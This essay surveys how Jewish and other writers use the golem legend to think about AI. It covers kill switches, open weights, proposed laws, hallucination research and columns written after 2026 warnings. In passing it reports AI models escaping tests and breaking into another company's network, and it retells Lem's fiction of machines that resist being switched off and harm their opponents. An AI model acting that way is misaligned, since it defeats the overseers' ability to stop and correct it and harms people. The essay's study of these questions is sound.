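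Control Room also deals with a problem that the legend describes well. In the version Kwiatek tells in *What, if not golems?*, Loew forgets to deactivate the golem one Sabbath, and it goes on a rampage. A golem keeps running unless somebody remembers to stop it, whereas the jobs that depend on Control Room can't get any more output from their models if it breaks down or if somebody turns it off or tampers with it.

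This is a better off switch than Knopf thought we had, but it covers less than a reader of the legend might expect. The 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitor decides to stop the job, and some of the time between the alert and the end of the run in September may have been spent on that decision. Halting a model doesn't undo what it has already done, just as stopping the golem doesn't dry the flooded kitchen. So far the system covers OpenAI's frontier research, with other research jobs to follow. According to 凤凰网, the company has separate ways of taking its public services offline.

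A company may find it hard to stop even its own models everywhere at once. Experts quoted in Stan's article point out that large models run in data centers around the world, designed so that no single failure would bring everything down. The company may not control all of those data centers.

None of this helps with open weights. A model's weights are its parameters, which some developers publish as files so that anyone can download and run the model. Whoever runs a copy can still shut it off by cutting the computer's power, but the developer can't. The developer can take down the original files, withdraw the license or release something safer, but the copies people have already made will still work. The Facebook model that somebody leaked to 4chan in 2023 was an early example. The golem legend has no equivalent, because no rabbi in it gives out a golem that other people can copy.

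At the end of the Prague story, Loew puts the golem in the synagogue attic in case anyone needs it again. The Aish essay takes this as a sign that the golem is too dangerous to use and too useful to throw away. A halted model is in much the same position, because its files remain and somebody can start it again. OpenAI wrote that it would not resume training the model from the September incident, which leaves open what happens to the files.

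Politicians now disagree over Knopf's other question, who should have the authority. Stan describes two bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave control of the switch with the companies. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. No order to a company can stop an open model running on someone else's computer.

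An off switch also does little unless the makers are willing to use it. Aish's *Judaism & AI* quotes a description of the golem as dependent on a maker who was "able and willing" to end it. Shragge wrote that if chatbots ran amok, meaning that they became tools for scams and misinformation, people should render them *met* (dead). His own examples show that people were already using them that way, and nobody switched them off because they were too useful for other things.

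The Jewish News rabbi doubted that anyone could stop or even pause AI development. That was a bit too pessimistic about a single company, since OpenAI paused some of its work in August and again after the September incident, but those pauses fell far short of an industry-wide one.

### Present harms and loss of control

These essays differ more than their shared image of a golem out of control suggests. Several are about things people already do with chatbots. Paul Socken, a retired professor of Jewish studies, rejects the idea of a machine takeover in Jewish Journal. He argues that AI will instead empty people of depth and complexity, because they will accept imitations of thought and art without noticing the difference. He blames people who read only summaries and snippets. People could well be losing depth, but he gives no evidence that AI is the cause, and by his own account the bad habits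 came before AI.

| Author or outlet | Present harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Shragge | Falsehoods, scams, propaganda, malware | Only in the sense of misuse |
| Newman | Bias, energy use, misuse, careless reliance | People forget to set limits |
| Baroff | None in particular | Systems that misread orders, or that nobody can switch off in time |
| Aish | Misinformation, in passing | Self-copying, drifting goals, the paperclip maker |
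| The Jewish Press | Errors, environmental damage, stolen work, weaker study | AI that becomes too big to contain |
| Dauber | None in particular | Power that its makers could never fully control |
| Frank | Hidden values, unfair decisions, false confidence | Mentioned only in his golem essay |
| Moskovitz | Killings by weapons, suicide, hacking | None; people remain to blame |
| Knopf | Surveillance, military use, disinformation, concentrated power | No way of reversing what we have made |
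| Jewish News | Machines in prayer, where they don't belong | A serious malfunction |
| Jewish Journal | People lose depth and stop noticing | Rejects this as the main danger |

The most extreme warning comes from Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who brought up the golem at Vatican talks on behalf of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. According to *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026), he began with the Maharal instead of modern algorithms because he thinks anyone who wants to understand AI's existential risk, the risk that it ends or permanently ruins human civilization, should look at "the original robot".

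Hollander, who is also a rabbi, doesn't use the golem in his argument. He complains that Jewish discussions of AI have focused on what makes us human and on how synagogues and schools can use the technology, and have neglected whether it's safe. He separates the harm chatbots do to users from the question of whether anyone can reliably control the most capable models. He wants Jews to campaign on AI safety as they have on civil rights and the climate.

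He is a little unfair to the golem essays, since more than half of the writers in the table worry about control in some form. But most of them offer only advice to be wise, humble or careful. Frank asks for audits and a way to appeal, and Knopf asks for laws and treaties. Neither proposal comes from the golem story, and Knopf draws his from Nehemiah.

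## Why do some Jewish writers reject the comparison, or draw hope from it?

Writers who use the golem to warn about AI disagree about the danger, but they agree that an AI system is something like a golem. Other Jewish writers are less sure. One computer scientist thinks ChatGPT is the golem's opposite, a patent lawyer finds the legend mostly encouraging, and others are tired of hearing about golems.

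### The opposite of the golem

Mitch Marcus is a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on getting computers to process human language. In Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, which discusses the ChatGPT of May 2023, he calls AI researchers like himself "the practical kabbalists of the 21st century". But he thinks they have made something very unlike a golem. The golem could think but not talk, and in his view ChatGPT is the reverse. The golem also had the word "truth" on its forehead, whereas ChatGPT works with the probabilities of word sequences, in which truth plays no part.

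To explain the last two differences, Marcus describes a programming exercise he set his students for about fifteen years. The program counts how often "upon a" occurs in a large collection of text, and how often "time" comes directly after it. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that "time" follows "upon a". Once the program has done this for every pair of words, it can generate text. It starts with two words, picks a third at random but favors the probable ones, then moves along by one word and picks again.

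When the program learns from Shakespeare, it produces lines like "Indeed the duke; and had a very good friend." If it uses three-word sequences instead, it produces better lines, such as "Will you not tell me who I am?" With four-word sequences, it almost reproduces the original text.

Longer sequences also require far more counting. A text with 5,000 different words has 5,000 × 5,000, or 25 million, possible pairs. Marcus correctly calculates that there are 125 billion possible triples, and there are 625 trillion possible four-word sequences. Nearly all of these sequences never occur in real text. Shakespeare's works contain fewer than a million words, so at most one in 125,000 of the possible triples could appear in them. Most four-word sequences that do appear have only one continuation, and a program that can only count has to copy it.

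Marcus explains that ChatGPT uses "some very powerful applied mathematics" instead of a table like this. Its neural networks combine guesses over sentences, paragraphs and whole essays. They can also look back thousands of words and ignore the ones that make little difference. But he thinks the basic idea is still the one in the homework.

### From prediction to reasoning

The next step in Marcus's argument is the weak one. He writes that ChatGPT just predicts the next word over and over, so "it follows that it can't reason". It will probably complete "2 + 2 =" correctly because its training text contains many examples. But Marcus thought it was unlikely to solve a problem in which Alice has two apples, Bob steals one and Cheryl eats another, unless it had seen many others with the same template.

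This follows for the homework program, which can only look up what came next in the past, but not for a neural network. "Predicting the next word" describes what the model produces but doesn't specify how. If a text ends with "so the number of apples Alice has left is", one good way to predict the next word is to subtract. Developers have since also trained models directly on whether their final answers are right, which further pushes the models toward methods that work.

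The results are now hard to reconcile with Marcus's conclusion. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked six sets of physics problems that researchers use to test AI models. All six had flaws, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. On the corrected versions, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set when it had four attempts at each. Its average over single attempts better measures its reliability, and these problems are well posed and have definite answers, unlike many research problems.

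For four of the sets, the corrected scores leave out the faulty questions. This might have inflated the model's scores if it had failed those questions, but in many cases it had found the correct solution where the official one was wrong, which it can't have done by repeating the official answer.

The apple problem was Marcus's prediction about what the program could do. If he replied that none of this is real thinking, he would be making a different point. He also regarded ChatGPT as a step toward something better. He suggested combining many models, each doing one small part of a task, with other programs that check the results. He thought this might work well where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Today's coding agents, which write a program, run it and fix what fails, succeed partly because of that kind of checking.

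### Fluent falsehoods

Marcus is much more persuasive about truth. His favorite use of ChatGPT was asking for biographies of people about whom there is some information online, but not much, such as colleagues at other universities. It made up details about them, usually flattering ones. When he asked for his own biography, it got his field and some of his contributions right, but wrongly said that he had a doctorate from Stanford and that his first job was at the University of Texas at Austin.

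He attributes the mistake to how people write academic biographies. They nearly always say where the person earned a doctorate, and Stanford is a likely name to find there. The model was trained on too little text about Marcus to make the right university more likely. He doubts that training a model only on accurate text would help, because Stanford would still be a likely word at that point in a biography.

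Later research supports Marcus on this. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training text. Its questions are about concepts that don't exist, so any confident description must be invented, and models respond to them much as they do to rare real concepts. It also cites research that attributes part of the problem to training that encourages models to answer even when they are unsure. Marcus didn't mention this cause, which is more hopeful because developers can change how they train models.

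*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with programming requests that were impossible or involved things that don't exist. The largest models backed up their inventions with version numbers, quotations from vendors' manuals and troubleshooting tables. Even the model that invented the least made up some standard commands on a control task that it could have solved properly.

One result from that test fits Marcus's account less well. The three models that invented answers least often flagged a problem in 29% of the cases where they still invented one, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The pattern was fairly weak across all 17 models, but it suggests that some detect when a request makes no sense. Truth seems to have some influence on what these models write, though not enough to prevent the false answer.

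A writer in J. Weekly puts Marcus's point slightly differently, saying that a language model tells you "things it thinks are probably true". This is a fair summary for well-known subjects, but on little-known ones a sentence can be probable without being likely to be true, which is how a model produced the false claim that Marcus has a Stanford degree.

Marcus doesn't want people to stop using language models. His son, who designs computer systems, uses one to draft code every day, then reads it over and fixes it. Marcus approves because somebody who understands the tool takes responsibility for the result. But he calls it unacceptable to sell the technology to a public that will believe its output.

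### Would a talking golem still be a golem?

Most golems are mute, as Marcus says, but in the Talmud's story silence is only the clue by which Rabbi Zera recognizes that the man Rava made is artificial. If the man had answered, he would have been just as artificial, but Zera might not have noticed.

A few golems do talk, so the ability to speak doesn't disqualify something as a golem. The New Atlantis mentions one that rebukes its maker, the prophet Jeremiah, because people will now say "there is no God in the world but you". Jeremiah accepts the rebuke and decides that golem-making is worth studying to understand the process, but not to carry it out.

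Some later authors thought that only God could give a creature speech. A chatbot would be harder for them to explain than any golem, because they would have to admit either that people can give speech too, or that speech isn't the sign they took it for. Marcus takes the second view. Following the critics who coined "stochastic parrot", he argues that people tend to assume that whatever speaks fluently means what it says. Friends who know this can enjoy ChatGPT as a magic trick, but other users are deceived.

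This is an objection to Zera's test. A chatbot would pass the test, and Marcus thinks the public is making the mistake Zera would have made.

His other two contrasts depend on which golem he has in mind. The one that flooded the kitchen in Prague showed little thought, but Yudl Rosenberg's golem of 1909 carries out missions among people outside the ghetto and finds ways to communicate without speech. As for truth, the word on the forehead kept a golem alive but didn't make it truthful. Still, Marcus notices that a mute servant can't say anything false, which the warning essays tend to overlook.

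### Rosen's four camps

*Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* (2023), by Michael Rosen, an attorney and writer in Israel and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from a patent dispute. The American inventor Stephen Thaler had applied for patents in the name of his machine DABUS, which he says invented a food container that robots can grasp and an emergency light. Israel's patent office asked the justice ministry for an opinion based on Jewish law. Michael Vigoda, the official who wrote it, compared AI to fruit, pigeons, honey, fish, servants and interest on a loan. He concluded that whoever creates the AI owns anything it invents, and the office rejected the applications.

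Rosen thought that Jewish legend could offer more than these legal comparisons. He sorts opinions about AI into four camps, by whether they hold that the machines are becoming independent of their makers or remain automatons, and by whether they see that as good or bad. Two years later, *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Rosen, 2025), an essay adapted from his book *Like Silicon from Clay*, matched each camp with a figure from folklore. The figures include the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses a living person, and the maggid, an angelic voice that teaches through one.

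| Camp | What its members think of AI | Rosen's examples | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Autonomists | It is or soon will be independent, and will do great good | Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen | The golem |
| Negative Autonomists | It is or soon will be independent, and may be catastrophic | Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky | The golem that goes bad |
| Positive Automatoners | It extends human abilities, and helps if people design it well | Orly Lobel, Yasuo Kuniyoshi | The maggid |
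| Negative Automatoners | It is a mere mechanical aid, and its shortcomings do harm | Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus | The dybbuk |

(Gary Marcus is a psychologist and a different person from Mitch Marcus, who would nevertheless fit into the same row.)

The categories are useful, but they overlap. Rosen quotes OpenAI, the company Altman runs, calling the move to superintelligence both "hopeful" and "scary", so it belongs in two of them. Klavan (2025), in *AI and the Divine Test*, finds a more serious problem. Rosen describes the Autonomists as believing that machines have or will have some measure of autonomy, whether we call it sentience, awareness or consciousness. Klavan points out that these are different things, and a machine might act on its own without feeling anything. This matters for the warnings because an agent that breaks into another company's network is dangerous whether or not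 it is conscious.

Rosen's reviewers disagree about where he stands. Arthur Herman, in his Hudson Institute review, *The Golem in the Machine*, says that Rosen clearly has the most sympathy with the Positive Automatoners. But Tevi Troy, a former White House aide, quotes Rosen as "most sympathetic to the Positive Autonomist viewpoint" in his Washington Free Beacon review, *Will AI Be Our Golem or a Dybbuk?*, and Klavan also places him in that group. Herman seems to be wrong, though he complains that the two labels are annoyingly similar, and Rosen does make them easy to confuse. In his 2023 essay, Rosen wrote that parts of AI would soon be autonomous, but that we must insist on controlling machines "as if they were automatons".

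### Under control at all times?

In the 2023 essay, Rosen describes the golem as a well-meant servant that exists to help the community and must never harm the innocent or act for its own benefit. He says the texts specify that humans must stay in control of it "at all times". He likewise wants AI developers to have good motives, people to welcome what the machines can do, and somebody to always be able to shut them down.

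His main evidence for the rule about control is the Talmud's story of Rava and Zera, which contains no such rule. Rava makes a man and sends him to Zera, a colleague, with no sign that anybody controls him on the way. Zera, who didn't make him, turns him back to dust with a few words. The story suggests that a sage could easily get rid of an artificial man, but it doesn't address whether people must always be able to do so.

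Rosen has better evidence about motives. Eleazar of Worms, one of the German pietists, told anybody who made a golem to purify himself first. The thirteenth-century Spanish mystic Abraham Abulafia taught that using such knowledge for the glory of God sanctified God's name, but that using it out of love or hate, or to kill an enemy, was a sin. Rosen also repeats an old observation that the Hebrew letters of "golem", spelled without the letter vav, add up to 73, the same as those of *hokhmah*, "wisdom". He takes it to mean that making a golem both requires and produces wisdom.

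But the people who wrote those rules didn't want a servant. The New Atlantis points out that the golems in most of the old sources were neither useful nor dangerous. Rosen says the medieval and early modern Jews who imagined the golem were looking for a savior from persecution. But the golem as savior appears to be much more recent, and Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* calls the legend's actual history "rather modern and Christian". Rosen has combined the pure motives of the medieval mystics with the usefulness of a twentieth-century hero. Abulafia condemned making a golem to kill an enemy, so he might also have had doubts about making one for protection.

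The same New Atlantis essay, from 2013, similarly criticized an earlier hopeful book, Rabbi Byron Sherwin's *Golems Among Us* (2004), which used the legend to support biotechnology within limits. Sherwin relied on a Talmudic saying that a human being can become God's partner in creation. In context, the saying is about a judge who gives a completely true verdict, and has no obvious connection with making things. The essay also suggests that the older sources may mention so few problems because only the most disciplined and pious people were allowed to make a golem. If so, those sources offer little reassurance about AI, which is made by companies rushing to sell it.

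In the stories, even golems that do useful work can become dangerous. The golem of Chelm scratched or crushed his maker, depending on the version, and the one in Prague turned violent on a Sabbath evening. Rosen acknowledges more of this danger in 2025. He retells a story in which the Prague golem grows curious about its own abilities and begins to defy Rabbi Loew, who panics and erases the word from its forehead. In *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, an excerpt from the book in the Washington Examiner, he says that golem stories usually ended unhappily. He also quotes the historian Gershom Scholem, who warned in 1965 that a golem may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control".

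Rosen's best defense is that "at all times" is a rule for us, not a description of the stories. A tale about somebody who loses control can be a good argument for keeping it. That seems fair, but it makes the legend less hopeful than he wants. The rabbis of Chelm and Prague were learned and meant well, and they still got into trouble. Their stories support only the weaker claim that somebody can eventually stop a golem, though doing so sometimes causes harm.

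In *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, Ambrus gives a reason to doubt that total control is the right goal. He thinks the tension between the modern golem's human and subhuman sides makes it uncontrollable. He argues that Facebook has a similar tension, since its subhuman part works under its masters' total control but also powers an operation that looks more and more human. On this view, a company can control every part of a system and still lose control of what the whole system does.

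Rosen's book concludes from the golem tales that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with using human creativity to fashion life. Klavan objects that the tales seem to forbid exactly this, since by Rosen's own account they end with the creature's destruction. His objection fits the story of Jeremiah's golem, but not all the tales. Nobody in the Talmud blames Rava, and the medieval pietists considered their rite an act of devotion.

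Rosen prefers voluntary standards to regulation because he suspects that big technology companies ask for rules to keep out competitors. He also wants a kill switch, and his example comes from a February 2024 paper about AI chips that regulators could check remotely and disable if somebody broke the rules. This example is hard to reconcile with his preference for voluntary standards, since regulators would control the switch and would need binding rules to enforce.

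The Dayton Jewish Observer's *The tipping point* draws a similar hope from the legend. It says that people have never joined in a "universal call" to get rid of golems or AI permanently, because they expect the benefits to outweigh the danger. Instead, they choose limits such as human oversight, liability and kill switches. The claim depends on the word "universal", since Yudkowsky has called for shutting AI development down and the golem of Chelm was never revived.

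### The dybbuk and the maggid

A dybbuk is in one way a better model for chatbots than a golem, because it talks. In S. Ansky's play *The Dybbuk*, the spirit of a dead young man, Khonen, enters Leah, the woman he loved. A language model likewise produces speech that comes from other people, some of them dead, because it learned from their writing. Mitch Marcus's objection that golems are mute doesn't apply to the dybbuk.

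Rosen uses the dybbuk mainly to describe the bad habits that a machine picks up from us. He relies on the psychologist Yoram Bilu, who studied old accounts of exorcisms in Jewish communities. According to Bilu, possession let a person express a forbidden desire and blame it on the spirit. The exorcism then corrected the person, and the whole episode strengthened the community's rules. Rosen wants people to find and drive out the prejudices in their machines in a similar way.

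In Rosen's later essay, the maggid represents the better side of the same process. Joseph Karo, who wrote the standard code of Jewish law in the sixteenth century, recorded that a maggid visited him at daybreak and promised that God would make his work succeed. Rosen hopes that AI will serve as our maggid and bring out the best in us.

Klavan noticed that Rosen's book is inconsistent about who the spirits are. In one sentence they are human beings, because "our spirit and consciousness inhabit the robots we create", and in the next they are the machines. Klavan asks who is the ghost and who is the machine. Both could be true at different stages, since people's words shape the model and the model then influences people, but Rosen would need to say so. The Washington Free Beacon review adds to the confusion by describing a maggid as a spiritual adviser who steers the dybbuk in the right direction,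 whereas Rosen treats the maggid itself as a possessing spirit.

The dybbuk and the maggid also provide no way to decide which traits to expel. Rosen's own example, quoted in the same review, is Google's image generator, which drew black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings after the company tried to make its pictures more diverse. Rosen writes that Google let its inner dybbuk replace its maggid. But Google's staff were trying to correct a bias, so they presumably thought they were driving a dybbuk out. In the old communities, a rabbi and the congregation settled such questions, and Bilu's research suggests that they did so partly to make people conform. Rosen would leave much of the decision to companies and industry groups.

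Other writers have used the dybbuk without this psychology. Chess's *A Demon in a Box?* begins its discussion of the mythology around AI with an antique wine cabinet that a man listed on eBay in 2003. He warned that it held a dybbuk and that bad things had happened to him since he bought it. This spirit is dangerous in itself, whatever its owner's faults, and the advice is to leave the box shut.

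Herman was "intrigued, but not convinced" by Rosen's book. He wasn't sure that its conclusion, that our better angels should overpower our darkest instincts, was any more insightful than what people say at most AI policy summits. He also wished the book had discussed mainstream Jewish and Christian teaching, which he considers a better moral guide than the kabbalah's obscure teachings, and China, where he thinks the darkest uses of AI are already under way.

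Herman then proposes his own version, in which America's AI industry is the golem, China is the dybbuk, and the Judeo-Christian ethos is the maggid. This version probably undermines Rosen's project more than Herman's criticisms do. Herman draws a quite different policy from the same three figures, which suggests that the policy comes from the writer and not from the folklore.

### Tired of the golem

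Rabbi Gil Student, who edits TorahMusings.com, complains in The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025) that much of the Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the legal status of a golem. He is impatient even with the famous question of whether a golem can count toward the quorum for prayer, and writes that of course it can't, because it isn't a person and certainly isn't a Jew. He finds Tzvi Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous" because it rests on stories that nobody has to take literally.

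Later scholars also asked whether meat is kosher if a golem slaughtered the animal, whether a golem's corpse makes people ritually impure, and whether a golem may keep lost property it finds. Student enjoys these questions as intellectual exercises, but points out that nobody alive has seen a golem.

The second half of Student's column contains the best reply to his complaint. The scholars who asked such questions were working out how to live with beings that fit none of the usual legal categories, and Student thinks this problem will soon be widespread. He gives an example from the seventeenth-century rabbi Isaiah Horowitz. In the Bible, Joseph reports his brothers' misbehavior to their father, and later tradition says that they ate from living animals and behaved improperly with girls. Horowitz excused the brothers by suggesting that the animals and girls were artificial creations. Student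 writes that, as a general principle, this would make it perfectly moral to assault a lifelike female robot, which he can't believe.

Student looks for a solution in the work of Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century scholar in Tunisia, who held that some laws, including those against murder and theft, are so plain to reason that they bind people without a command. Student suggests that these laws might also bind a golem or an AI, and that people might likewise have to refrain from harming such beings, because society would otherwise fall into chaos. He calls these preliminary thoughts. The idea that an AI is bound by such laws doesn't help much in practice, since concluding that it is obliged not to steal won't stop it from stealing. The idea that people must not harm it is more useful, because it gives them a reason to treat a machine decently without first deciding whether it has a soul. Student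 concludes that the golem analogy is incomplete but helps people ask the right questions.

Jewish Journal quotes Rabbi Yosie Levine, who wrote a book about Ashkenazi, on another reason people keep returning to the golem. He says robots, clones and embryos raised new questions, and Ashkenazi's ruling gave scholars somewhere to start. That seems a good enough reason to begin with the golem, but not to rely on it alone.

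Joshua Freundel uses the golem comparison himself in an essay in The Jewish Press, and directs his impatience at Modern Orthodox leaders. He argues that when rabbis and teachers use chatbots without explaining the limits, other people will take their example as permission for anything. He names Sara Wolkenfeld and Rabbi Jonathan Ziring as exceptions. One could add Student, though a newspaper column falls far short of the clear public guidance Freundel wants. The golem comparison can't provide that guidance either, because it gives a school a reason to be careful but no way to decide, for example, whether students may use a chatbot to translate a commentary.

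David Zvi Kalman, who studies technology and Judaism at the Shalom Hartman Institute, makes the broadest criticism. He earlier argued in *Judaism at the Speed of Technological Change*, published in the journal Sapir, that Jews treat the moral problems of the future as secondary to Israel, antisemitism, education and Jewish continuity. *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (Kalman, 2024) adds that Jews who write about AI hardly read one another. Rabbis were writing about artificial life in the 1960s, and he counts at least a dozen articles in academic or legal journals since then, but new writers keep starting from the beginning.

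Kalman mentions golems only once, in an aside, and calls their usefulness as a stand-in for AI "debatable". He wants Jewish leaders to move away from the language of *halakhah*, Jewish law, because the people who make the biggest decisions about AI don't ask rabbis for rulings. He fears that rabbis will rule on whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings into a chatbot so that the grandchildren can "speak" to it, but won't ask whether companies should sell such a thing at all. For these larger questions he recommends *aggadah*, the parables and moral reflection in Jewish tradition, which include the story of Rava's man.

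Kalman's own argument may be the best reply to his doubt about the golem. If Jews need a way of talking about AI that other people understand, the golem is one of the few Jewish ideas that many non-Jews already know. Herman, who isn't Jewish, has been fascinated by it since he heard about the 1920 film in junior high school, so he wouldn't have needed an explanation of the title of Rosen's book.

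Kalman prefers to think of AI as a child that is growing in power and imitates its parents too closely. He rejects the idea of AI as a god, which he considers idolatrous and convenient for developers, because nobody can hold them liable for what a god does. A child's parents owe it a long-term duty of care. Comparing AI to a child is attractive, and it has something in common with the golem comparison, since Ashkenazi also considered whether a righteous man's golem might count as his child. But parents expect to give up control as a child grows, and nobody thinks they should be able to switch the child off. The golem is the better comparison in that respect, at least while developers can't tell how a more powerful system will behave.

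Like Kalman, Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden on AI policy, wants religious leaders to take part in the wider argument. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), he says he hopes faith leaders are getting across that AI already affects almost everybody and that the power to design and deploy it shouldn't belong to a very few people.

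## How do writers outside the Jewish press use the golem?

Several of the columnists who used the golem in general newspapers in 2026 were reacting to the same news. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that two former safety researchers at the company had publicly warned days earlier that threats to humanity's existence were getting too little attention. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July. These events gave opinion writers in several countries a reason to write about a machine that people might not be able to stop. Some of their columns depend on the golem for their argument, while others use it for little more than the title.

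### The missing shem

In Czech usage, the *shem* that animates the golem also gives its holder command of it. The film comedy *Císařův pekař a Pekařův císař* ("The Emperor's Baker and the Baker's Emperor"), from the early 1950s, shows this literally. Its golem is a clay monster bound with metal hoops, and whoever puts the shem, a ball, into the hollow in its forehead gives the orders. Emperor Rudolf II tries and fails. Matěj, a baker posing as the emperor, and an alchemist named Scotta then get the ball and bring the golem to life. Matěj tames it and uses its energy in a bakery to help ordinary people, an ending that fits the film's origin in communist Czechoslovakia.

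The political analyst Jiří Pehe, a former adviser to President Václav Havel, retold the film in the online newspaper Deník Referendum on 20 November. His article, *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole. Nikdo k nim nemá šém* ("Modern technologies are slipping further out of control. Nobody has the shem for them"), argues that humanity really has made something like a golem and has no shem to stop it (Pehe, 2026).

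Several events prompted Pehe's column, including warnings from AI developers and incidents that summer in which models escaped from tests. The latest was a collapse of air travel in the United States, with more than 11,000 flights cancelled and over a million people affected. The reported cause was an outdated router that technicians were trying to replace at a small airport in Arkansas. Pehe adds that French supermarkets had to throw away tons of frozen food after hackers disabled their freezers, and that other hackers, allegedly North Korean, stole more than six billion dollars in bitcoin.

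The column's argument depends on the golem, because without the missing shem it would be a list of unrelated failures. But only the escaped models fit the claim that nobody was in command. Somebody did command the attacks on the freezers and the bitcoin, so in those cases the shem was in the wrong hands. The film prepares readers for that danger better than for a shem that nobody has. The router fits neither case, because it stopped working, while a golem that runs wild does too much.

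Pehe's image is also slightly backwards. In the film and in most Prague legends, including the Sabbath story he retells, a golem without its shem is only clay or dust. He fears a golem whose shem is still in place but out of reach, which is closer to the tale of Chelm.

In Pehe's account, President Trump dismissed the warnings as a manufactured panic and said that he himself was the guarantee of safety. Trump later met the heads of the largest AI companies and told the public that the United States basically couldn't regulate AI, because it would lose the race with China. That is a decision not to use whatever control a government has. Pehe criticizes the decision, but he understates the responsibility of the people who made it when he writes that "nobody has the shem."

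Pehe draws on two thinkers who worried about technology in general. Havel warned of the mindless self-propulsion of industrial civilization, and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave a lecture on technology in 1953, which Pehe misdates to 1935. In Pehe's summary, science and technology may come to act like a being with its own interests and treat people as its tools. This explains why the column includes a router, but it also makes the threat much vaguer than an AI agent in somebody else's network.

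Two months earlier, Pehe had written a narrower column, *Neregulovaný vývoj umělé inteligence je hrozba pro lidstvo. Politici přešlapují* ("Unregulated AI development is a threat to humanity. Politicians are dithering") (Pehe, 2026). It opens with Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pehe blames politicians who put immediate power and money first. He warned about AI there without the golem, so he seems to have needed it only to connect AI with the later column's other subjects.

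The Czech press also points out that little of the legend is originally Czech. *Skutečný příběh golema* ("The true story of the golem"), published in Reflex in June 2026, says the rise of AI has made the tale especially topical. It adds that the connection with Prague and Loew came later, and that a golem could also be a woman.

### Golems in the headline

Zsuzsa Szentgyörgyi's column *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the golem be stopped?"), published in the Hungarian daily Népszava in 2026, responds directly to the September warnings. She stresses that they came from leading developers and the most powerful executives in the business, not from dreamy humanists or sentimental environmentalists.

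Szentgyörgyi takes most of her argument from another Prague story, Karel Čapek's 1936 novel *War with the Newts*. People breed intelligent newts as cheap labor, and several distinguished thinkers warn that the breeding has to stop. Nobody listens, because the newts are so profitable, and humanity ends up at their mercy. She thinks AI is going the same way. She describes data centers built on hundreds of hectares, with their own gas power stations because the public grid can't supply them, and says competition keeps the builders from even slowing down.

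She also answers optimists who point out that people once feared trains and mechanical looms too, and sent guards with red flags ahead of the trains. She replies that those machines are safe today because many rules govern their use, and that she knows of little international cooperation that would do the same for AI.

The golem appears in the column's title, in two pictures (one of them an AI-generated image of Loew and the golem) and in the closing paragraph. She ends with the familiar story in which Loew forgets to deactivate the golem and it turns destructive. This doesn't match the rest of the column, where she complains that people who know the danger keep building because it pays. The newts fit that complaint much better. The legend does let her contrast the saintly rabbi with the scientists, executives, politicians and generals in charge of AI, whom she calls anything but saintly.

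In Canada, Frampton (2026) responded to the same news with a different myth. *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* compares AI to Pandora's box, which Zeus told Pandora never to open. The comparison is harsher in one way, because nobody can put the hardships back in the box, while somebody usually stops a golem.

Vladimir Ovchinsky published the column "Digital Golem" (*Цифровой Голем*) in October in Zavtra, a Russian nationalist newspaper. The golem of the title isn't the one from the legend. The column begins with a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet, which had just listed 17 catastrophic threats to health. According to Ovchinsky, the commission found that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI could wipe out humanity, and it put the possible loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly the same as from obesity.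 He also cites Anthropic's statement, made while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, that its models might pose a catastrophic or existential threat.

Ovchinsky then turns to *Golem XIV*, by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Lem wrote it in 1973 as the introduction to an imaginary book, and published it with the book's lectures in 1981. The story takes place in the 2020s. The US Army wants an ideal commander, because seconds now decide battles and a human officer loses time waiting for a computer's advice. Around 2023 the machines begin to quarrel with people. Golem XIV scolds generals and senators for incompetence. Other machines break off contact but keep working, though nobody knows what they are working on or where they get their power. When a team arrives to switch one off, it can't get into the server room, and a two-year investigation fails to discover who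 gave the contradictory orders that day. Some opponents of AI then set out to blow up the machines. In a series of apparent accidents, their car brakes by itself, their radios fail and several of them fall ill.

This part of the column repeats, almost word for word, a story Wojciech Orliński had told in a Polish weekly. In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata. Lem już to opisał* (2026), he complains that researchers who warn of extinction avoid saying how or why a chatbot would cause it, and he offers Lem's fiction to fill the gap. A Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *"Он убьет нас всех"* (2026), followed on 11 October, and Ovchinsky names the Polish magazine as his source. Orliński is partly joking. He warns that much of Lem's prose was meant as a joke, and suggests that the experts' warnings come from Lem because two leading AI researchers are Polish.

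Most golems are silent and obedient, but Lem's machine lectures its makers, despises their orders and is cleverer than they are. Its name is also an acronym, for "General Operator, Longrange, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodelling", so Lem made the same sort of pun as Harris and Raskin about fifty years earlier. "Digital Golem" teaches nothing about clay or rabbis, but it describes how a machine without hands might defend itself, which the legend can't do.

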